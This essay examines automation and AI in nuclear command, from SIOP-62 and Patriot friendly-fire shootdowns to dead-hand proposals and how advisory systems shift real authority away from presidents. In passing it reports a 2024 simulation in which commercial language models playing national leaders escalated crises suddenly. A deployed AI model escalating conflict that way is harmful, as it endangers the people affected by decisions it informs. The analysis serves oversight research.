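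General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the nuclear war plan SIOP-62 to President Kennedy in September 1961, in a briefing whose text Scott Sagan published in *International Security* in 1987. The plan had fourteen options, but they differed mainly in how many forces had time to prepare. At full strength, it would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the planners had designed it to be executed as a whole, and that leaving out categories of targets would make it less effective. A president who wanted to answer a Soviet attack without destroying China had the authority to order that, but his staff had prepared no good way to do it.

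Civilians both asked for the single plan and later changed it, so this was not a military usurpation. They had wanted one plan partly because the air force and navy's separate plans had their bombers and missiles getting in each other's way. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, ordered a revision, and the plan that followed in 1962 allowed a president to withhold some strikes. But the revision took more than a year of peacetime work. If war had come during that year, Kennedy would have had formal authority over the choice, but the people who had written the options would have held much of the real authority.

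AI could be used at the same point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who placed planning among the riskier uses of AI. The report describes planning as creating war plans that become menus of options for leaders.

### Were the codes all zeros?

Those who configure a system might also undo a civilian decision without removing any equipment. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, accused Strategic Air Command of doing this with the code locks that McNamara had ordered for the Minuteman missiles. According to Blair, it installed the locks but set the codes to zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digits. He said this lasted until 1977, and that McNamara was outraged when Blair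 told him about it decades later.

In a statement prepared for Congress, which *Foreign Policy* reported in January 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair had direct experience of the launch procedures, but he was describing a checklist from about thirty years earlier. The Air Force has the records and also a strong interest in denying the charge. The motive he alleged is plausible, because commanders at the time did worry that codes might not reach them in a war. That doesn't prove his account, which should be treated as disputed.

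If Blair is right, an inspector who checked only whether the missiles had locks would have missed that the locks did nothing, because discovering that required asking what the codes were.

### The aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

The evidence is much better on the two friendly aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003, because official inquiries examined what happened. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

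A British board of inquiry named the classification criteria as one cause of the Tornado's loss. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. There were other causes. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and little of that training covered false alarms.

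The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot as a whole in 2005. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a defence against heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The system's design and the crews' training suited a war in which a fast object heading for the battery was probably hostile, and that prior, in the terms of the calculation above, was far too high for Iraq.

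The crews' final say over firing counted for little, because a minute was too short for them to reconstruct a classification that programmers had defined years earlier for enemies in general, and those programmers were not in Kuwait to explain it. The crews' trust in the machine was also partly configured, since it came from training that somebody had designed rather than from temperament.

### Who configures nuclear systems now

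In the United States, many people in many organisations configure the automation in nuclear command. In *On the Precipice*, a paper on modernising American nuclear command, Hays (2026) notes that the head of Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise and has a centre to coordinate it, but he thinks too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. More than 200 acquisition programmes contribute to the network, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The specialists at its February 2025 workshop knew of no government guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or metrics for comparing them with alternatives. The workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may exist. Rule-based automation already merges data for early warning, so somebody has already chosen some of the rules.

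In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy statement, which Hays quotes, mentions weapons, the validation of orders and "positive human actions in execution". These all protect the steps that follow the president's decision, but a threshold, a training set or a menu of options has its effect before that decision.

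In its March 2025 statement to the Senate, Strategic Command promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as executing it. But the officer who passes on a warning may have had no part in deciding what triggers it. The statement also says the command requires data scientists with AI expertise, so it evidently wants some of the people who configure its systems on its own staff.

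Settings can also affect who takes part in a decision. Hays imagines software that reroutes messages around damaged equipment and accidentally leaves out a key decision-maker. He calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, which, unlike Eisenhower's predelegation, would need no signature. He rates the risk as medium, lower than that of an automated launch, but a programmer who thought only about keeping the network running could easily create it.

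Private companies do much of this work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defence contractors that build AI tools for command decisions and have partnered with leading AI companies. It also describes JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. A contractor might tune a detection program for conventional air defence, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor, and the program's output might later reach people deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun.

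In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for general national-security work, not for nuclear command. When a government adopts a general-purpose model, the company has already done most of the configuration, including choosing the training data, the requests the model refuses and the way it expresses doubt. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five commercially available models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five showed some escalation, and in some runs it was sudden and hard to predict. A planning staff that adopted such a model would also adopt tendencies that nobody in government had selected. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it is unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI for NC3 at all.

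Suppliers' accuracy figures can make a configuration hard to judge. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The other 7,000 could all have been false alarms or all missed events, and a government would want very different thresholds in the two cases. The company also says its software has prevented mistakes by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases only resembled nuclear escalation. The article does not show that any of this software is part of American nuclear command.

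The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, reports that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. An engineer may see a 90 per cent threshold as a measure of quality, while the officer who receives the alarm may see it as a fixed property of the machine, so neither would feel that he had made a decision about nuclear war. Nouws (2026) argues in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Dutch dissertation on government algorithms, that public servants underestimate their influence on such systems as long as they don't think of themselves as designers.

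### Can civilians check the settings in peacetime?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that civilians gain from delegation to configurers, because it is the easiest kind for them to control. A commander in war makes a judgement once, under pressure, where no politician can supervise it. Eisenhower could brief his generals, but he could not find out in advance how each would read an ambiguous attack. Officials can test a system's setting in peacetime. They can check what the system would report for a given set of readings and, if they object to the result, change the number and run the test again. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them, and a computer does not have an official's personal prejudices.

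The argument is right about what is possible, but civilians have made poor use of the opportunity. Calm conditions give reviewers time but also remove any pressing reason to look. Johnson's "Furtherance" instructions named the wrong enemies for more than four years while the superpowers were at peace. Eisenhower approved SIOP-62 after his own adviser had inspected it and complained. The Army had years before the Iraq War to narrow Patriot's criteria but did not. Dutch politicians approved the regulations and budgets that automated student grants, yet according to Bovens and Zouridis they never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable.

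A useful review would first have to find the settings. Even the experts could not extract the rules from the Dutch benefit and tax systems, and an American reviewer would have about 200 programmes to examine. Each programme would need a record of its thresholds, assumed priors, defaults and training data, including who chose them and why.

Reviewers would then need the settings in a form that a politician can judge. Few ministers have a view on whether a setting should be 0.9 or 0.99, but they could form one if they knew that 0.9 means counting a false report as nine times as bad as a missed attack, and 0.99 as ninety-nine times as bad. It would also help them to see which past false alarms would have reached the president under each setting. The 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape would be an obvious test.

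Hays names proprietary systems and excessive compartmentalisation as key barriers to accountability, and he wants independent audits with adversarial testing. If a government buys a company's predictions without the right to examine the model, its reviewers can only rely on what the supplier tells them. The contract would have to give reviewers access to the data and thresholds, and stop the company from updating the software without approval.

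Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament should see how designers intend to translate a law into software before the government adopts it, and that a permanent body might supervise such systems afterwards. Both ideas could work for nuclear command, but their proposal to publish the decision rules could not, because an enemy who knew the threshold could plan an attack that stayed below it or fake one that crossed it. The reviewers would need security clearance, independence from both the command and the contractor, and the power to reject a system. They should also be free to conclude that something simpler than AI would be enough.

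The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of everything that might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. It warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system. Because reviewers can only sample a learned classifier's behaviour, a clean result gives less assurance than it would for a program written by hand. Reviewers would also have to examine the system as installed, not only the approved design, and repeat the review whenever circumstances changed, since a threshold that suited one enemy may be wrong for the next.

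Peacetime review is weakest for settings that people may need to change during a crisis. In the worked example, raising the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 cut the evidence needed by a factor of 101. Someone must be able to make that change because a peacetime estimate would be badly wrong once war was likely. If the watch officer can make it, a military officer is again exercising discretion during a crisis. If only the president can, he must approve a statistical assumption while missiles may be on their way. Civilians could limit beforehand how far the prior can be changed and require two people to agree to any change, but they would first have to define what counts as a crisis.

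## Automation as a tool of central control

Civilians who check a system's settings in peacetime gain control only if the system later follows those settings. A well-built machine should do this more consistently than an officer would. On this view, automation involves no delegation, because it lets central leaders enforce decisions that used to depend on other people's obedience.

### What a leader stands to gain

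Eisenhower had to wonder how his generals would interpret their instructions, but a machine does not form its own judgment about when a war should start. If it does the wrong thing, the cause is a fault or a badly written rule, and testing may reveal either one. Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation, used properly, can convey leaders' wishes quickly and help ensure that forces carry out launch orders faithfully.

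A machine can also separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, as the permissive action link (PAL) does. Engineers could apply the same principle to other steps, such as targeting. If a missile accepted targets only from the capital, its crew could guard and maintain it but not aim it.

Automation may strengthen central control most by giving leaders more time. Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them or cut them off give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and they can postpone that step if they stay informed and connected for longer. The United States introduced an automated network in 1968 to send nuclear orders to its forces. Once an operator had started it, the network could transmit the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance drones could stand in for lost satellites, and that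 networks could repair themselves after jamming or physical damage.

Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If officers need 8 minutes to confirm the attack and 10 to send the order and launch, the president has 12 minutes to decide. Software that cut each of those steps to 5 minutes would give the president 20. Automation can therefore allow a slower, more careful decision, if leaders use the saved minutes to think. But the shortened steps also leave fewer chances to catch a mistake, which Horowitz and colleagues consider a drawback of speed.

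Central control becomes harder to keep if the government sends the weapon on patrol without any crew. A nuclear-armed drone would have no pilot who could misuse it, but also nobody on board to disable it. If the radio link failed, its behaviour would depend entirely on its software. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran and ended up in Iranian hands. General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear mission. In 2012 a Russian air force general had said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

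### The lock as a precedent

The history of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock on nuclear weapons, is the best evidence that a device can strengthen central control. In the late 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of the warheads until war broke out. When members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases in late 1960, they found that the soldiers had little real control over the warheads. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, later recalled allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs on board, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. Agnew and the committee pressed for a lock, and engineers at the Sandia laboratory developed the PAL.

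In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that the locks would give some protection against a deranged individual and would deter units from firing without authority in a tense period. The concern was at first about allied forces, but the order also covered American units.

Many commanders disliked permissive action links (PALs) because the code to unlock a weapon might fail to arrive. The US Navy kept PALs off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War. It could argue that a submerged submarine might never receive a code, and that nobody was likely to steal a missile at sea.

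Where the government did fit the locks, it could keep weapons near the front without giving up control of them. Bombs could sit on alert aircraft in West Germany while a higher headquarters held the ability to arm them. In Feaver's terms, the United States could disperse its weapons and still keep its command assertive.

But the armed forces kept the codes. The president's card authenticates an order but does not unlock a warhead. Predelegation continued after the locks were installed, so a general with advance permission needed either the codes or weapons that did not require them. The PAL moved the ability to fire from people in the field to senior military headquarters. Even that assumes commanders used the locks as intended, which Blair disputed for the Minuteman missiles.

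The precedent is also limited because a PAL can only block a launch. If it fails in the locked position, the weapon stays unusable and people can look for another weapon, whereas an automatic launch system that fails might launch weapons. The PAL's success is therefore good evidence for machines that withhold the ability to use nuclear weapons, but it provides very little evidence about machines that exercise it.

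### Leaders who distrust their officers

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" can keep control. They think this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite. They make the argument in two sentences and do not test it.

Some evidence fits the idea that automation can be a tool of central control. Arceneaux and Feaver expect leaders who fear coups to centralise control of their weapons, and automation is one way to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that a claim to have automated nuclear launch may be more believable from an autocracy known to distrust its military. Their point concerns what foreigners would believe and does not show what such autocracies actually do.

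The historical record gives the argument less support. No distrustful regime is known to have put a fully automatic launch system into service. South Africa relied on separate vaults and parallel chains of officials, and China on central storage and political commissars. Soviet leaders made it physically impossible for their officers to launch in peacetime, but they rejected the crewless version of Perimeter. North Korea's law provides for an "automatic" strike, but this most likely means standing orders to officers. Schwartz and Horowitz note that political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions, and a ruler who distrusts his generals may well distrust the people who program an automatic system too.

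Automation could make a coup more dangerous. Suppose a hundred crews hold a country's missiles. A plotter who seizes the capital has to persuade those crews to accept his orders, and some may refuse. If automation lets five trusted agents run the whole force from one building, he needs only their cooperation or their codes.

Distrust alone is a reason to lock weapons away, which doesn't require artificial intelligence. A locked arsenal becomes a liability only when the leader also fears a sudden attack that would kill him before he could release it. Arceneaux expects states with serious threats both abroad and at home to hand their weapons to commanders early in a crisis, and an automatic system would let the ruler avoid doing so. If Horowitz and colleagues are right, automation should tempt states with both fears, and North Korea is the obvious candidate. Their own main prediction is simply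 that the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike will be the most willing to take risks with automation.

### A president who decides in advance

Americans have also proposed an automatic system, for reasons unrelated to coups. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach American command centres without warning.

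Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose the matching approved response, and direct the forces to carry it out. They wrote that the United States could instead build forces able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, or station missiles close to its enemies to put them under the same time pressure. They admitted that AI would not solve every problem and that every option carried serious risk. They said their main concern was that the problem of shrinking decision time be taken seriously, whichever remedy the country chose.

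The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system and the Soviet Dead Hand. Lowther and McGiffin had tried to head off the comparison by explaining that their system would be far more than a dead man's switch, because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. But that difference makes the proposal look more like delegation. The automatic version of Perimeter would have had one response to three conditions, whereas the American system would have to interpret an attack before choosing among several responses.

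Five years later, the two men proposed a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would meet advisers in peacetime, work through possible enemy first strikes, and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack under way, and the president would decide. In automatic mode, the system would authorise the matching response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

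The peacetime session is the best part of the plan. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the regular exercises for nuclear command, so a president could first face the decision during a real attack. A president who had already spent several days on the options would probably choose better, and would also learn how many of the existing options came from military planners. The session would therefore increase central control without requiring AI.

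Automatic mode is much harder to defend as the president's own decision, because no real attack will exactly match a rehearsed one. Suppose the president has approved a limited reply to 10 warheads and a full-scale reply to 100, and 40 arrive. If the system uses the reply approved for the closest rehearsed attack, it needs a definition of "closest". By difference, 40 is closer to 10, since the gaps are 30 and 60. By ratio, it is closer to 100, since the ratios are 4 and 2.5. The choice between a limited and a full-scale nuclear war would then depend on which definition an engineer had used.

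Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is that several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This reduces false alarms as long as the algorithms do not share the same weakness, but it slows the response to some real attacks. If three independent algorithms each recognise 95 per cent of attacks, all three will recognise only about 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In roughly one real attack in seven, a person would have to resolve the disagreement with perhaps six minutes left, which is the situation the system was supposed to prevent.

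O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, doubted that the new weapons had changed much. A Russian hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time to respond. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real but long-standing danger. American missile submarines at sea would survive all these attacks.

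Second, O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would cope better than people with missing or misleading data, and he thought it might do much worse. An enemy has good reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war, and would probably damage sensors and communications once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. O'Brien also objected that nobody can hold a computer accountable for a decision to kill millions, though under this plan the public could blame the president who switched the system on.

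O'Brien's most damaging argument is that surviving submarines remove the need to respond within minutes. His other remedies include mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort carried on submarines, as the British do. The letters would protect retaliation by entrusting it to submarine commanders, which gives up some central control to keep a human judgement. Lowther and McGiffin would instead keep control at the centre and rely less on human judgement.

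### Threats that a computer would carry out

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States, but a government might also automate its weapons to get its way in a war it had started. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer programmed to fire would do so despite that risk. By switching one on, a leader could in theory make the threat believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window.

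Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO in vague terms not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In later versions he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had done so. One version left the launch to humans, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

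In the first study, one version of the text stated outright that Putin would make the final decision, and the other stated that a computer would. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the contrast, so they removed it from the two later studies. The table compares responses to the automated threat with those to the explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
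|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would fire if NATO defied it | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

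In the first study, 20 per cent of participants who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human one. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after either explicit threat.

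The members of parliament (MPs) were less willing to defy the automated threat than the human one, which is puzzling because they thought it no more likely to end in nuclear use, at just under 40 per cent for each. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. The effect is small and should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The difference of 9 percentage points amounts to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, and on the original seven-point scale the shift was only 0.18 (p ≈ 0.04).

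The design also gave the automated threat an advantage that a real one might lack, because participants learned from their own intelligence services that the system existed and was running. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in their 2026 article that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, and that a government that gains from claiming to have automated its weapons has reason to bluff. Horowitz and colleagues had earlier compared a government that can't prove it has automated its weapons to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, and so loses control of the car without frightening anyone.

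The experiments measured how people in a threatened country respond to one hypothetical scenario. They did not test whether a leader would accept such a system, or what a cabinet would do after missiles had been launched. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and argue that NATO countries should not build such systems. A cautious reading is that automation made the threat somewhat more frightening to the British public and may have made some politicians more willing to give way.

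### Giving up tomorrow's choice

A leader who automates a threat has complete control at the moment he switches the system on. He chooses the line that the enemy must not cross and the punishment for crossing it, without needing any officer to agree. If the enemy crosses the line, the leader can no longer change his mind, which is the only reason his threat is believable. Once the system is on, the enemy's actions or a faulty sensor determine whether nuclear war begins.

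Suppose a leader threatens a rival but keeps the final decision on whether to fire. The rival defies him half the time, and he fires in one in ten of those cases, so the chance of nuclear use is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Now suppose he automates the threat, so that the computer always fires if the rival defies him, and the rival does so only 40 per cent of the time. Automation raises the chance that the rival gives way by 10 points, from 50 to 60 per cent, but it raises the chance of nuclear use by 35 points, from 5 to 40 per cent. It would be worthwhile only if he valued the rival's concession at more than three and a half times the harm of a nuclear war.

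The result depends on how strongly automation affects the rival. In this example, defiance would have to fall from 50 per cent to 5 per cent before automation stopped adding to the risk of nuclear use. The effect Schwartz and Horowitz found among the MPs was closer to about 10 points, although their survey measured support for a policy rather than the chance that a government would follow it.

The leader could try to avoid the dilemma by keeping a secret override. He would then control the choice both now and later, as long as the rival did not suspect the override. But every leader would want an override, so a sensible rival would assume there was one and treat the threat much like an ordinary one. The more choice the leader keeps, therefore, the less believable his threat is.

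Leaders give up less by binding themselves in advance when the promised action is retaliation for a nuclear attack, because they might well have ordered it anyway. This makes Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode easier to defend than the Russian threat in the experiments. But a president who switched that mode on could no longer decide that an attack was an accident, or that a smaller reply would end the war sooner.

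Some weapons can commit a leader to a nuclear strike even when a person orders the launch. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Russia's nuclear torpedo, at its reported top speed of 70 knots, would need about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If its operators could not recall it, a government that launched it and then wanted peace would have to negotiate for more than two days while the torpedo travelled toward its target.

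### Generals, refusals and experts

Even where automation strengthens the centre, the centre may not be civilian. In Pakistan it would strengthen the army, and in North Korea Kim Jong Un. Automation can enforce whatever division of power its owners choose, so a government could give part of each code to an elected civilian, as South Africa did when it sent codes through two ministers, or require two civilians to act together. But the people who already control the weapons would have to agree, and those who most need a civilian check are the least likely to accept one. Even the elected president who introduced PALs in the United States left the codes with the armed forces.

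Automation may also remove people who would have questioned an order or a warning. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even. But he had what he later called "a funny feeling in my gut", and he correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. An automatic system with only the same satellite data would have had no basis for rejecting the warning.

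Petrov, however, questioned a warning, not an order to launch. Armed forces work hard to ensure that crews obey such orders. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last days as president, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Such an instruction would have been informal, with no clear legal basis.

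Defenders of central control can also argue that officers should not have this check at all. A general who may refuse a president's order has a veto over an elected leader, and the independence that led Petrov to doubt his screen also led LeMay to talk of attacking Soviet bombers on his own judgement. This objection is serious, but a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate after an officer has wrongly held back, whereas nobody can undo a launch that an officer should have stopped. A lock that requires a code prevents a crew from firing on its own initiative but still lets it refuse to fire when the code arrives, while an automatic launcher removes both kinds of independence.

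A remaining objection is that leaders who rely on a complex system come to depend on the specialists who understand it. Leaders depended on specialists long before computers. Kennedy could not have built a PAL, but he could understand what one did, and an inspector could test it by entering the wrong code. Feaver and Geers warn that unless political leaders understand a military doctrine and actively support it, they and their officers will come to understand it differently. They were writing about predelegation, but an automated system can create the same misunderstanding between a president and the system's designers.

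Lowther and McGiffin's answer is to put social scientists and military operators on the design team alongside the programmers. That would probably catch some mistakes, but it would also give the president more experts to trust. How much trust is needed depends on what the machine has to determine without human input. A president can learn in an hour what a code lock does. The president could spend weeks studying the rehearsed scenarios for a system that matches attacks to replies, and would still have to rely on someone else's judgment about how it would handle an attack that nobody had thought to rehearse.

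## Systems that advise, and the promise of a human decision

No government has announced an AI system that can order a nuclear launch. The AI that officials acknowledge in or near nuclear command sorts data, helps analysts and defends networks. The largest nuclear powers promise that a person will make any decision to use the weapons. That promise would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but its meaning is much less clear when a machine has prepared most of the information the person has.

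### What is in service in late 2026

Officials have confirmed more about AI's role in data analysis than about its other uses in nuclear command. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Correll does not identify the systems in the passage Kimball quotes.

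Six months earlier, John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems. Both can be true because an analyst in Omaha can use AI on satellite images without connecting it to the equipment that carries warnings and orders.

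Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. The known and announced uses of AI mostly support planning and monitoring, and many are in conventional operations.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes early-warning systems as semi-automated, with equipment that detects and tracks possible launches and people who interpret the results. Machine-learning software is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.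 Other ideas are still proposals, such as comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with known ones, or using AI to detect a faulty sensor before it causes a false alarm.

Network defence is the clearest case of AI inside nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), revisiting their article from two years earlier, mention the cybersecurity of NC3 as an area where the Pentagon is making progress. They also think nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent conventional operations in Iran.

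The public evidence on nuclear planning consists mainly of recommendations. Lin sees opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, as long as people still make the critical decisions. No official document discussed here confirms that AI routes or checks nuclear orders.

Even less is known about other countries. The editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems, but does not identify a Chinese or Russian nuclear system that uses AI.

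It is also hard to say which systems count as part of nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan points out that many conventional sensors and networks feed, or could feed, into them. A language model might summarise reports for an intelligence officer, whose assessment then reaches a nuclear planner without any mention of the model. A list of AI systems inside NC3 would not include that model. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has influenced what they are told.

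### The right to decide and the power to decide

If a machine has shaped everything a president knows about an attack, it may matter little that only the president can give the order. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole explain how one person can have the formal authority to make a decision while another effectively makes it. In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. If she learns which project suits her best, she chooses it. If only her subordinate knows enough to recommend one, she approves his recommendation because a blind choice would be worse. He then has real authority over the decision, even though she keeps the formal right to make it.

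A simplified version of their model shows how the balance can shift. Let E be the probability that a president works out independently which response to an attack is best. Let e be the probability that an advisory system finds the response that its design favours. If the president approves the system's recommendation whenever he has no view of his own, the system effectively decides with probability

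(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the president has only ten minutes, so E is 0.2, and e is 0.9. The system then decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time, even though the president signs every order. With an hour, E might rise to 0.6, and the system's share would fall to 36 per cent.

How much this matters depends on whether the system favours what the president would have wanted. If α is the probability that it does, the president gets his preferred response with probability E + (1 − E) × e × α. In the ten-minute case, that is about 85 per cent when α is 0.9 and 56 per cent when α is 0.5. The people who configure the system largely determine α, and a president cannot learn its value during an alert.

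Aghion and Tirole include urgency and an overloaded boss among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a nuclear alert has both. They also give a reason to accept some loss of control. A subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find things out, so a boss who interferes constantly gets worse information. Overruling software does not make it gather less information, so this reason for leaving a subordinate alone is weaker for a machine.

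If an official in a warning centre must approve 100 machine recommendations during a shift but has time to check only 20, the official has formal authority over all 100 but real authority over at most 20. The true number could be lower. A check may reveal little if the official relies on the machine's own summary of the evidence, and if the machine chooses which 20 recommendations to flag, it also controls which ones the official checks.

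Spot checks can still affect the recommendations an official doesn't check, because an official who finds one mistake may reject the whole batch. If 5 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 68 per cent of the time. If only one is wrong, the chance is 20 per cent. Random checking therefore often reveals a system that makes many errors, but it usually misses a rare mistake, the kind most to be feared in a missile warning.

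A president who relies on human planners, as Kennedy did with SIOP-62, can ask a general why he left an option out, and another general may disagree with the first. An advisory system offers the same protection only if someone present understands it well enough to explain why it left an option out, or has reached a view without using it.

### Do people follow the machine?

The figures in the example assume that a president without a view of his own accepts the machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Kimball and Shanahan both warn of this bias in people under stress, but neither reports an experiment. Experiments in other fields show that it exists and varies a great deal.

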